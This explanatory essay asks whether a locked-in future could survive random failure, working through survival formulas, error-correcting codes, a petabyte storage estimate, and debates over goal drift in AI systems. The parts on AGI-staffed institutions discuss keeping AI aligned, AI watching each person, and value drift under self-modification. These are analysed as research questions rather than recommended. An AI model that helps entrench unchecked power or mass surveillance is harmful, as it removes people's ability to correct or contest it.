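# Can a locked-in future survive random failure, and what would its upkeep cost?

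## What lock-in means and why small failure rates add up

In writing on the long-term future, lock-in is an event after which some important feature of that future, open until then, is very unlikely to leave a narrow range. Human extinction would be one example, and the founding of a world government able to keep one constitution in force for millions of years would be another. The idea matters most to longtermists, who hold that the effects of present actions on distant generations carry great moral weight. A decision this century that could still shape life in a million years deserves far more care than one the next generation will reverse.

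Random failure works against lock-in. Disks decay, clerks miscopy, and disloyal officials replace loyal ones. Even a malfunction with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any given year would occur about a thousand times over a billion years. A civilisation that wants to hold something steady for that long has to find and repair failures before they add up, which takes resources.

### How writers define lock-in

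Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in exactly in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023; first published October 2022). They say a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if its outcome is notably uncertain before that time and a much smaller set of outcomes has any non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations. This observer knows far more than anyone alive, but still treats the weather, or the exact DNA of people not yet born, as random.

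They are especially concerned with global value lock-in, in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a reduced set and are very unlikely to adopt values from outside it. They also find it useful to count lock-in that isn't permanent, if it lasts for at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord says lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. He describes the loss of humanity's potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures, whether through extinction, collapse or dystopia. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object that this wording depends on who has the ability to make the change. For example, an AI system whose builders gave it a strong aversion to amending a constitution could amend the text but never will. It is debatable whether amendment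 is "almost impossible" in that case, but its probability is clearly low. The three writers admit that their own definition, based on probability, puts a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess in the same class as a society that has reflected at length, stays open to argument and is merely unlikely to change its mind.

William MacAskill, another philosopher, calls theirs the best definition he knows but still finds the term awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he points out that "lock-in" suggests a state with no exit, while in some of the central cases the people in power could leave it but don't. Defining lock-in as the persistence of one state also leaves out cases where an early event has lasting effects but no single state persists. A society might settle into an endless cycle of boom and bust, or the United States rather than China might become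 the dominant power and then change its form of government many times. MacAskill therefore uses "persistent path-dependence" to mean effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is.

How often a lock-in fails depends a good deal on how wide a range of outcomes it permits. A lock-in of "some form of elected government" survives changes that would end a lock-in of one particular electoral law, so it fails less often under the same conditions. An estimate of how long a lock-in could last means little unless it specifies what would count as losing it.

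### What has to last

The preserved state is whatever somebody wants to keep fixed: a text, a set of values, a mind, or the way an institution acts. A text in a vault only has to avoid decay, but an institution that acts on the text can fail in three separate ways.

The institution can lose the record of its values. The record has to survive in enough detail to settle cases its drafters never imagined, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think writing carries too little information for this. They propose storing whole minds, human or artificial, which the institution could consult about new situations.

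An institution can also keep a record of its goals but stop acting on them. The pharaoh Akhenaten ended the worship of Egyptian gods other than Aten, but the traditional practices gradually returned after his death because his successors had different goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect this kind of failure to become avoidable with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. An institution could then give all its essential work to systems that share its goals and do not die.

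The remaining way for lock-in to fail is loss of power. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war, regardless of what its officials still believed. For this kind of failure, the three writers assume a dominant institution, meaning one that has uncontested military and economic power and tries to keep that power.

The arguments about the record and about power seem solid to them, but the argument about behaviour seems somewhat less certain, since they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of change in an AI system's goals. That uncertainty matters because any one of the three failures ends the lock-in, so their rates add, and the highest rate mostly determines how long it lasts. If the record fails once in a trillion years, power once in a hundred billion and behaviour once in a million, the lock-in lasts about a million years on average,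 and better archives would not noticeably lengthen that.

### The survival formula

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the preserved state fails, given that it has lasted so far. Biologists use the same quantity to study ageing. The 2018 paper *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* describes it as the probability that a typical individual now alive will soon die.

To survive ten years a thing must survive each of them in turn, so the yearly chances of survival multiply. When the yearly hazards are small, the product is very close to an exponential of their sum:

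S(T) = exp(−H(T)), with H(T) = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt

Here h(t) is the hazard rate at time t, H(T) is the total hazard up to time T, and S(T) is the chance of lasting until T. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply this formula to civilisation's chance of surviving the risks from its own technology. It applies equally well to a constitution or a set of values.

To have a 99% chance of lasting a billion years, a locked-in future can face a total hazard of at most about 0.01, because exp(−0.01) is about 0.99. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 100 billion a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that humanity's natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. That upper bound is about a hundred thousand times the allowed hazard, though the true risk may be much lower.

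Any constant hazard, however small, makes eventual loss certain. The total hazard grows in proportion to time without limit, so S(T), the probability of surviving to time T, falls towards zero. At 10% a century, the chance of survival is about 35% after 1,000 years and about 3 in 100,000 after 10,000. Constant hazards occur in nature. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) concludes that extinction among the even-toed hoofed mammals is memoryless, so an old species is as likely to die out in the next period as a young one. The naked mole rat's risk of death is also nearly constant throughout its life.

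A locked-in future has a chance of lasting forever if its hazard keeps falling fast enough. If the hazard starts at 10% and halves every century, the hazards of all future centuries add up to no more than 20%, and the chance of lasting forever is about 81%. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an example from Ord in which a risk of 1% a century shrinks by a tenth each century, leaving a chance of just over 90% of never failing. If the risk stayed at 1%, the future would last another 100 centuries on average.

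The table compares these cases with a hazard that falls more slowly.

| Hazard per century | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 billion years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, constant | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 0 |
| 1%, constant | 90% | 37% | almost 0 | 0 |
| 10%, then a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on | 74% | 59% | 19% | 0 |
| 10%, halving every century | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
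| 1%, shrinking by a tenth every century | 94% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The middle row, where the hazard is inversely proportional to elapsed time, marks the dividing line. The hazard keeps falling, but its total still grows without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures divide the hazard by the square of elapsed time while growing technology raises it. If technology grows more slowly than elapsed time, the total is finite and civilisation may last. If it grows faster, the total is infinite and civilisation will not last, even though safety measures keep improving.

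Lindy's law is the empirical rule that technologies and other things that do not perish naturally have an expected remaining life proportional to their age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that this rule implies a power law for survival, under which the chance of surviving falls toward zero over time. If a 1,000-year-old institution can expect to last another 1,000 years, it has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the age of 10,000 and a 1 in a million chance of reaching a million. Great age is therefore good evidence that an institution's risk of failure is low, but not that it is low enough for the institution to last for cosmic spans of time.

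MacAskill describes a way the hazard might fall faster, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government makes itself secure for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, uses those twenty to secure the next forty, and so on. How well this works depends on the chance of failure at each step, which he doesn't quantify beyond calling success "very likely". Twenty-seven steps would carry the government past a billion years. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the chance of getting that far is about 6%; at 99%, it is about 76%. If the risk per step never shrinks, the government eventually falls, because doubling the length of each step at the same risk only makes the hazard fall in inverse proportion to the government's age.

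Few of the claims in this debate are about forever, though, and a society can survive a constant hazard over a finite period if the hazard is small enough. In the forum post's example, a risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year, never reduced further, adds up to about 1% over a trillion years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that a society which stops developing is stuck with a positive hazard and cannot survive indefinitely, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. Both can be right, because a stagnant society with a hazard of 1 in 100 billion a year would run a risk of only 1 in 100,000 over a million years. We can't tell from the formula whether a society could get its hazard that low before it stopped developing.

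### Passive objects and repaired systems

A clay tablet in the ground lasts only as long as its material, but a library can outlast every book in it by inspecting its holdings and recopying damaged books. Upkeep is all the continuing monitoring, repair, replacement, testing and defence that keeps a preserved state in place.

Upkeep makes the most difference when combined with redundancy, which means keeping more copies or parts than are needed so that some can fail without loss. Suppose a record exists in three copies, each with a 1% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others. If nobody looks after them, the chance that at least one survives 1,000 years is about 1 in 7,700, and three more copies would only double that chance. Now suppose someone replaces failed copies at the end of each year. The record is then lost only if every copy fails in the same year. With three copies,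 the chance of that is one in a million each year. Doubling the copies to six squares that chance, making it one in a trillion, which is well inside the limit of 1 in 100 billion a year.

Error correction provides a similar benefit with fewer resources. It stores or computes with extra information so a machine can detect errors and undo them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that it could keep digital records free of errors for billions of years.

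These figures assume that the copies fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single event or flaw that disables several copies at once, such as an earthquake under a building that holds all of them or a fault in the software that every site uses. If such an event destroys all six copies once in ten million years on average, the hazard is 1 in 10 million a year, regardless of how many copies there are or how quickly someone repairs them. Over a billion years, the record would face about a hundred such events. Storing the copies in different places helps protect them against earthquakes, but not against a flaw they all share.

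Drift, a change in the goals a system acts on, is harder to treat as a malfunction because it can happen while every component works as designed. An AI system that runs an institution has to learn facts and adjust its habits of judgement. If its goals are tied to the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, this learning may shift them. Error correction would then preserve the shifted goals as faithfully as the original ones. One remedy is to reset the system to an earlier, trusted version, but a system that keeps forgetting what it has learned is less able to deal with a changing world.

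### Where the two sides part

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that, once AGI exists, a sufficiently powerful institution could pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Others expect the goals of systems that learn and compete to drift, or to give way to the goals of better competitors, no matter how faithfully those systems copy their founding documents. The economist Robin Hanson, for instance, has described space colonisation with a great deal of variation and selection among the colonists.

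Both positions can use the same survival formula, but they disagree about its inputs. They differ on how often a single flaw would make every copy fail, and on whether a checker could recognise changed goals in a system that has learned more than the checker has. They also draw different lessons from the genes and institutions that have lasted longest. Two other questions are how much upkeep would cost, since somebody would have to keep paying for it, and which outside events no amount of upkeep could prevent.

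## The case that error correction makes preservation cheap

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that an institution lasting trillions of years is feasible. They don't predict that anyone will build one, and they warn that one with badly chosen values could be an existential catastrophe. Their examples of goals it could serve include making all of civilisation's future decisions democratically, banning certain weapons of mass destruction, paying reverence to a particular religion, and always doing what some chosen group of people would have wanted.

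### From stored minds to a lasting institution

The three writers propose storing minds as well as texts, because nobody can work out from the Bible what its authors would have thought of dilemmas that modern technology created. If engineers learn to emulate human brains in software, an institution could store its founders' minds and question them. Otherwise, it could train an AI system for this purpose. The system could spend a long time learning a concept, discuss edge cases with the founders, and keep enough data about them to infer what they would have said about other cases. Either kind of mind would be a file, which computers can copy exactly. A few kinds of values are hard to preserve this way, because they forbid their own lock-in or prescribe ways of deciding that can't stay stable for long.

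The institution also needs staff who act on the record. Past governments relied on soldiers, police and clerks with interests of their own, and many fell when those people rebelled or stood aside. Replacing them with AGI would require solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Nobody has done this yet. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that people could with enough time and effort, partly because lock-in needs only an easier version of the problem solved. Human-level systems would be enough, so the institution would never have to control anything much more capable than its own inspectors. It could forbid competing AI systems, which would allow its own to be slow and expensive. The founders might also accept systems that only mostly share their values, since the alternative is an imperfect handover to each new generation.

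The three writers call a system aligned if it never takes an action optimised to bring the institution down, even though it still makes mistakes. Those mistakes are therefore uncoordinated, like disk failures, and spare copies can correct them. Much of the case depends on this, because redundancy protects well against accidents but poorly against an opponent who knows where the copies are. The systems would also have to stay aligned as they learn, so the writers propose frequent resets and panels of judges. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

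To survive outside threats, the institution could keep copies of its software, staff and supplies all over the Earth, which would let it rebuild after anything short of a global catastrophe. Global natural disasters are rare, and asteroids and volcanoes threaten people worldwide mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight for years. Crops would fail, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy. To guard against human threats, a dominant institution could go as far as assigning a loyal AI system to watch each person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that it would only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, since a hack might do worldwide damage where power is highly centralised.

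They are less certain about the staff than about the record and outside threats, though they know of no credible objection to total stability. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think a society could more likely than not stay stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. The engineering results on error correction apply almost entirely to the record, which was already among the strongest parts of the case.

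### Majority votes and better codes

The simplest way to protect a bit is to store it several times, compare the copies at regular intervals, and overwrite any that disagree with the majority. If N copies flip independently, each with a small probability p between two checks, the vote goes wrong only when more than half of them flip. For odd N the chance of that is approximately

C(N, k) pᵏ, with k = (N + 1)/2

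where C(N, k) is the number of ways of choosing k copies out of N. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of flipping. Then a vote among three copies fails about once in 3,400 checks, among five about once in 100,000, and among seven about once in 3 million. Each extra pair of copies divides the chance by about 30, so failures fall exponentially while storage grows only in proportion.

Repetition is a wasteful code, though. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved the noisy-channel theorem, which gives the least storage that will do. A disk that someone writes now and reads later counts as a noisy channel. If it flips each bit independently with probability p, then its capacity, meaning the number of bits of message that each stored bit can reliably carry, is

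capacity = 1 − H(p), with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At any rate below capacity, there are codes that make the probability of error arbitrarily small, provided the message is long enough. When p is 10%, capacity is about 0.53, so two stored bits per message bit are enough. Fivefold repetition on the same disk would still get about 1 bit in 117 wrong, and reducing that error rate further would take more copies.

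Better codes succeed because each stored bit depends on many bits of the message. In a long block, the share of flipped bits is almost certain to be close to 10%, and a code that can repair slightly more than that will almost always recover the whole block. Shannon's proof did not show how to build such codes, but according to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, the best current ones come close to his limit. The chance of losing a block falls exponentially with the block's length, which is what matters most for a long-lived archive. An archive meant to last a thousand times longer needs only somewhat longer blocks and hardly any more storage per bit.

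### Reliable computation from unreliable parts

The hardware that compares and repairs copies can also malfunction. John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, treated error as "an essential part of the process under consideration" and asked how a machine made of faulty parts could still compute correctly. His design replaces each wire with a bundle of wires all meant to carry the same bit, and each part with many parts working in parallel. After an operation, another layer of parts takes majority votes among small, randomly chosen groups of wires, which brings the share of wrong wires back down.

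Suppose a voting part takes three inputs and itself malfunctions with probability ε, giving the opposite of the majority. If each input is wrong independently with probability a, the output is wrong with probability

a′ = (1 − ε)(3a² − 2a³) + ε(1 − 3a² + 2a³)

If the parts' error rate, ε, is 1% and 10% of the wires are wrong, one layer of majority votes lowers the share of wrong wires to about 3.7%, a second to 1.4% and a third to 1.1%. The share can't fall below ε, but errors don't build up from one operation to the next, and the majority of a large bundle of wires is then almost certain to be right. If ε is 20%, one layer raises the share from 10% to about 22%. For three-input parts, the highest tolerable error rate is one in six. Above that rate, the votes are less reliable than the wires going in, and adding more parts doesn't help. Ordinary computer hardware has an error rate many orders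 of magnitude below this limit.

The formula for the length of a computation is just as favourable. If n-fold redundancy cuts the chance of failure at each step to e^(−cn), where c depends on the quality of the parts, then a computation of w steps fails with probability at most w e^(−cn). Keeping that below a tolerance δ takes

n = (ln w + ln(1/δ)) / c

So the redundancy grows with the logarithm of w, and the whole computation takes about w log w operations instead of w. A computation of 10²⁴ steps is a million times longer than one of 10¹⁸, but it needs at most a third more redundancy.

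Later work clarified how far anyone can improve on this. Nicholas Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, showed that a constant factor of extra parts is enough for almost all Boolean functions, which turn a string of bits into a single yes or no. Some functions need the logarithmic factor. *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (1990) proves this for parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and replaces a 1977 proof by Dobrushin and Ortyukov that appears to be incorrect. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also cite a 1996 scheme by Daniel Spielman that does better than simple repetition when many processors work in parallel.

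Memory can be reliable in the same way. *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) builds on a proof that a memory made entirely of unreliable parts can store information reliably. It shows that a computer made of such parts can also process the stored information reliably. But the memory has to keep running. The computer scientist Péter Gács (1986) wrote that information stored anywhere during a computation decays "and therefore must be actively maintained". An error-correcting archive uses power, wears out, and protects its contents only while it runs.

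### Discrete data and independent errors

A vote among copies can restore a value exactly only if the permitted values are discrete. A bit that reads 0.97 can be reset to 1, but an analogue quantity that has drifted from 0.9700 to 0.9698 can't be corrected this way because both values are permitted, and averaging several copies only slows the drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see little difficulty here, because almost all AI systems run on discrete numbers and a discrete computation can imitate an analogue one to any precision. Error correction is less mature for quantum computers, but they know of no credible reason why AGI would need a quantum computer.

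Independence is a more demanding assumption. The formulas for voting multiply the chances of separate flips, which is valid only if one flip doesn't make another more likely. That seems reasonable for small faults in a chip, but a meteor that hits a computer affects every bit, and no error-correcting code inside that computer could preserve the data. The three writers rely on copies at distant sites to survive such events. These events are rare and usually conspicuous, so someone can replace a lost copy before the next site fails, but flaws that every site shares remain a danger.

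Many of the proofs also concern transient faults, in which a part gives one wrong output and then works again, but a worn-out part stays broken. In *Self correcting two dimensional arrays*, Gács (1989) saw reasons to believe that many of the same techniques would carry over to permanent faults. Over cosmic timescales, though, every part wears out, and the institution has to manufacture replacements.

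### A petabyte for a billion years

A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* asked how much longer a petabyte of data would have to be to keep the chance of any error over a billion years below 1%. A petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. Finnveden replied with an example of plain repetition, in which a computer stores each bit N times and resets every copy to the majority value once a day. He assumed an error rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day. A billion years is about 3.65 × 10¹¹ days.

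With only one copy, a bit flips about 5.5 times on average and has a 0.4% chance of never flipping, so its final value is about as likely to be wrong as right.

With three copies, the bit is lost if two flip on the same day. The chance of that is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or about 7 × 10⁻²², each day, and 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ over a billion years. Almost every bit survives, but a petabyte has so many bits that one or two million would still end up wrong.

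With five copies, an error requires three copies of the same bit to flip on the same day. The daily chance of this is 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, or about 3.4 × 10⁻³², for each bit. Over all the days and all the bits, the petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of surviving without an error.

Votes within one machine don't help if an earthquake shatters the disk or somebody erases the file. Finnveden therefore added five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of losing its copy on any given day. Each site would then lose its copy about once every three years, which he considered an overestimate for a careful operator. If someone notices each loss and replaces the copy within a day, the data disappears only when all five sites fail on the same day. The chance of that is 10⁻¹⁵ a day, so the data has a 99.96% chance of surviving a billion years. Storing five copies of each bit at each of the five sites takes a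 total of 25 petabytes.

The same formulas give the requirements for other periods.

| Period | Copies of each bit | Sites | Total storage | Chance that the petabyte survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 5 | 3 | 15 times | 99.96% |
| 1 million years | 5 | 4 | 20 times | 99.96% |
| 1 billion years | 5 | 5 | 25 times | 99.95% |
| 1 trillion years | 7 | 6 | 42 times | 99.96% |

Each further site multiplies the time by a thousand, and going from five copies of each bit to seven multiplies it by about 19 billion. The number of sites or copies needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the time. Total storage depends on the product of the two, so it grows with the square of the logarithm, which is still very slow. From the top row to the bottom, the period becomes a billion times longer and the storage nearly triples.

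Better codes would greatly reduce the total. At Finnveden's error rate, Shannon's formula implies that correcting a single day's flips takes less than one part in a billion of extra storage. Across sites, the operator could use an erasure code, which spreads a file over ten sites so that any five of them can rebuild it. That doubles the storage instead of multiplying it by five. Six sites would have to fail on the same day to destroy the file, and at Finnveden's failure rate the chance of that is about 0.008% over a billion years. The factor of 25 is therefore much more than the problem requires as he posed it, and an institution could reserve it for its most important files.

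His error rate came from a reply on a programming forum about computer memory, which he thought more volatile than long-term storage. The conclusion depends little on that rate. If it were ten times higher, five copies of each bit would leave a 9% chance of an error somewhere in the petabyte, and seven copies would make the risk negligible. If each site failed on 1% of days instead of 0.1%, seven sites would have a 99.6% chance of surviving the billion years.

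Slow repairs would do far more damage. If finding and replacing a lost copy took 100 days instead of one, each site would be out of action about 9% of the time, and all five would be out at once about every 9,000 years. Finnveden's scheme requires a working civilisation to supply electricity and replace failing hardware for the whole billion years. He considers this a modest requirement because the aim is to preserve such a civilisation anyway, and its essential machinery could run on similarly protected hardware. An untouched disk fails because its material ages, and no error-correcting code can recover the data once the whole disk has lost its magnetism.

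### Stability that builds on itself

An institution wouldn't have to achieve all this at once. In what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, rulers can gradually gain control over more things and for longer. A group might first secure its hold on power and fix particular laws later, or the whole world might commit to a few minimal norms that lead to stricter ones. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for indefinite lock-in, and MacAskill thinks it is probably possible to pass it already. He suggests that the American founders may turn out to have done so, because their constitution will have shaped the very long run if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds liberal ideas into institutions that AI systems enforce.

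Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a similar process that would make lock-in easier to begin. The rulers could spread the cost over centuries, start before the technology for total stability exists, and put off deciding exactly what to lock in. Some of the spending might happen anyway. If AGI speeds up technological change and conflict, leaders who only want to stay safe and in power for their own lifetimes may have to make society much more stable than it is now. Once they have paid for central enforcement of treaties, or for continuous vetting of essential AI systems, a few more orders of magnitude of stability might cost little, though the marginal cost could also rise.

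MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, applies the same idea to a more hopeful case. A one-month pause in frontier AI development, or a one-month global constitutional convention, could be extended step by step until people had reflected for as long as they needed. Jacob Watts, a reader, replied that the story of a government entrenching itself seems to hold the rulers' motives constant, whereas people who deliberate may change theirs. His point also counts against the original story, because a government that keeps doubling its horizon has to want roughly the same thing at every step. The case for lock-in therefore also has to show that the government's aims would stay fixed for that long.

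MacAskill's broader reason to expect stability is that the causes of past change may run out. He compares history to a ball that changes speed and direction as it rolls over a varied landscape but eventually settles in a valley. New technology has repeatedly upset old orders, but this would stop at technological maturity, when a civilisation has made every major invention. Even before then, better forecasting would help its rulers avoid many surprises and mistakes.

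Death is another cause of change that technology might remove. In MacAskill's example, a Stalin who had uploaded his mind in the 1950s could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The evidence on how much ageing matters is mixed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which indicates that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing.

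Even without immortality, people could preserve their values by designing successors who share them. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks people could probably come to choose their biological children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects all came into existence endorsing the regime would not need to watch them. People might also make their own convictions permanent, as a religious zealot could by choosing to become incapable of doubt.

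These arguments imply that the ball's landscape is less rough, but not that it is still. A ball settles because friction takes away its energy. If competition or continued learning keeps shaking the landscape, the ball can eventually leave even a deep valley.

Time may also favour lock-in, because a society that has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state and never leaves one will almost surely end up in one. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the probability of lock-in within 5,000 years is over 99%. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), argues similarly that open societies keep getting new chances to choose lock-in, whereas a society that favours it could make it indefinite within a few years. But if locked-in states ended at a rate of 1 in a million a year, the world would still spend about 99.9% of its time locked in, though each lock-in would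 last a million years on average and the next might preserve something quite different.

Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, also asks why so many past rulers failed to freeze their societies. The reasons he gives include ageing, the turnover of generations, limits on what a government can monitor, natural events, and the wish of elected governments to improve things. He thinks advanced technology could remove nearly all of these sources of change. His most concrete example is a virtual environment inhabited by digital people, with software that resets it whenever any key feature changes. But he calls his earlier account of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is "far from confident" in the argument.

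The agreement among these writers is less independent than it looks. On error correction, Karnofsky relies on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, and MacAskill recaps that paper's argument in his own words. Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, also accepts the paper's claim about error correction and says nobody has explicitly worked on the idea since. It then concludes that a digital entity in control of some domain could preserve its control "without error in perpetuity". The storage results alone don't support that conclusion, because keeping power is much harder than keeping a file intact and also depends on the alignment of the staff and the weakness of every rival.

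According to Karnofsky, competition between societies is the cause of change that technology seems least likely to remove. It might end if one power won outright, if the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved easier to defend than to attack. Otherwise, he thinks competition could strongly favour the most ambitious, productive and aggressive digital beings, until beings that do little but strive for resources populate most of the galaxy.

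## The case that goals drift and competitors win

In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, the essayist Brian Tomasik asks whether an advanced civilisation could stop its goals from changing. He leans toward thinking this would be pretty hard, though he calls the odds very unclear. Hanson is more confident that values will keep changing for the foreseeable future. Both doubt that a computer's ability to copy files exactly would hold goals steady in systems that learn, redesign themselves, compete for resources and respond to arguments.

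Majority votes and error-correcting codes protect against random faults, but only one of the sceptics' main arguments, the one about repeated self-modification, concerns such faults. The others concern learning, selection between competitors, and persuasion, any of which can change what a civilisation pursues even when all its machines work as designed.

Both sides agree that most agents would want to keep their goals. Tomasik quotes an example from Omohundro (2008), in which an arsonist alters an agent that loves books so that it enjoys burning them. The agent's present goals give it a strong reason to prevent this, so Tomasik expects rational agents to work hard to preserve their goals. People already try to preserve theirs with marriage vows and corporate mission statements, but they can't copy themselves exactly or return to an earlier state of their brains. Tomasik grants that preserving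 goals might become easier for minds that can.

### Values without a file of their own

The simplest way to protect a system's goals would be to write them in one file and guard it. Tomasik thinks this might work for a single AI agent with an explicit utility function (a formula that scores possible outcomes), since each later version would only have to keep maximising the same formula. But he finds it plausible that future AI will look more like an ecosystem or an economy, in which many parts pursue their own ends and no formula covers the whole. Even a single human brain contains competing impulses whose relative strength changes. In a 2017 post that Tomasik quotes, Hanson writes that in larger complex systems "a great many diverse parts end up influencing what such systems do".

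The goals of such a system aren't stored apart from the rest of it, so nobody could protect them separately. If a world government's aims emerge from bargaining among its members, those aims will change as the membership changes, even if every archived copy of the constitution stays intact.

Finnveden accepts much of this. When a reader of *AGI and Lock-in* asked about an AI system whose goals were cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking, he replied that storing the values file with enough redundancy would stabilise them. He had mostly written with the harder case in mind, in which values are mixed up with habits and intuitions. The stored minds that the paper proposes would partly help with this, because an exact copy of a mind includes its values wherever they lie. But once a mind starts working and learning, it changes. Its keepers then have to decide which changes to leave and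 which to undo, and they can't do this by comparing one small file with its original.

A government could also try to force every agent to have the same goals. Tomasik notes that totalitarian states tried something similar, with moderate but brief success. He thinks a digital government might do better, because it could edit rebellious impulses out of its subjects' code and look for signs of revolt with programs that need few resources. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the related point, in reply to Hanson, that an AI system avoids the usual conflicts between employer and employee because the employer designed it to specification. Ordinary software already follows human instructions almost completely, apart from bugs and malware. Tomasik warns, though, that erratic behaviour may become more common as software learns more of the goals that programmers now write by hand.

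Easy editing can also speed up drift. Human brains resemble one another and evolve slowly, which Tomasik thinks partly explains why some values appear in every culture. An AI system's architecture and goals could change radically in a short time. He therefore expects AGI to make goals drift faster than they do now, absent vigorous efforts to preserve them. Hanson disagrees. He argues that human culture already allows a very wide range of values, so he sees no reason for people who worry about drift to focus on AI.

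### Systems that grow rigid

Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, argues that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. People also change their values during their lives. Software is immortal in the same sense as AGI, but its values change too, and he says it "consistently rots".

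Organisations change partly because their members leave or die, which an institution staffed by AGI could avoid. People who change their minds are a closer comparison because no one is replaced, although ageing and new social roles may explain part of the change.

In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson hypothesizes that systems that adapt to one context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He sees the same tendency in brains, species, cells and product design. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire had objected that the internet runs on old software that programmers have patched for decades. Linux, for example, began as a way to run Unix on 386 personal computers and later became the basis of Android. If old programs grew inflexible, Lemire argued, every start-up would have to write its own database and web server.

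Hanson answers by separating content from architecture. Content is whatever programmers can easily change without changing the rest of the system, and architecture is everything else. He thinks Lemire's examples grew large and old because their core architecture suited a stable problem. When a new problem needs a different architecture, all the content built on the old one makes the change harder, until starting again is easier. Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock* reports more recent remarks in which he describes large systems becoming harder to change until "we throw them away".

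Rigidity doesn't change a system's goals, and a rigid system might even keep them better than a flexible one. But rigidity threatens lock-in indirectly, because an institution whose systems can no longer adapt has to build new ones and hand its goals over to them, and each handover could go wrong. How often it has to rebuild depends on how much its circumstances change. Hanson himself says Linux has lasted because its problem stayed much the same. A dominant institution that had halted technological change might therefore seldom need to rebuild, while one with rivals might have to rebuild whenever they did.

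Hanson has also suggested a partial remedy. In *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of emulated human minds, he guessed that these minds would grow fragile after a few centuries of experience and that copies of new scans of young people would replace them. Replacing the old minds avoids rot by discarding what they had learned.

### A billion changes in a row

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a remark that Tomasik takes from a 2014 paper by Waser, says that an AI system which doesn't prove its changes correct is "guaranteed" to go wrong in a billion sequential self-modifications. His reason is that each change carries its own conditionally independent chance of failure. If that chance is p and the system makes n changes, the chance that none of them fails is

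(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−np)

This is the survival formula again, with changes in place of years. For a billion changes it gives the following results.

| Chance of failure per change | Chance of no failure in a billion changes |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.005% |
| 1 in a billion | 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 90% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 99% |

"Guaranteed" fairly describes the top two rows. But at a rate of one failure in a billion changes, the system has a better than one-in-three chance of making every change safely.

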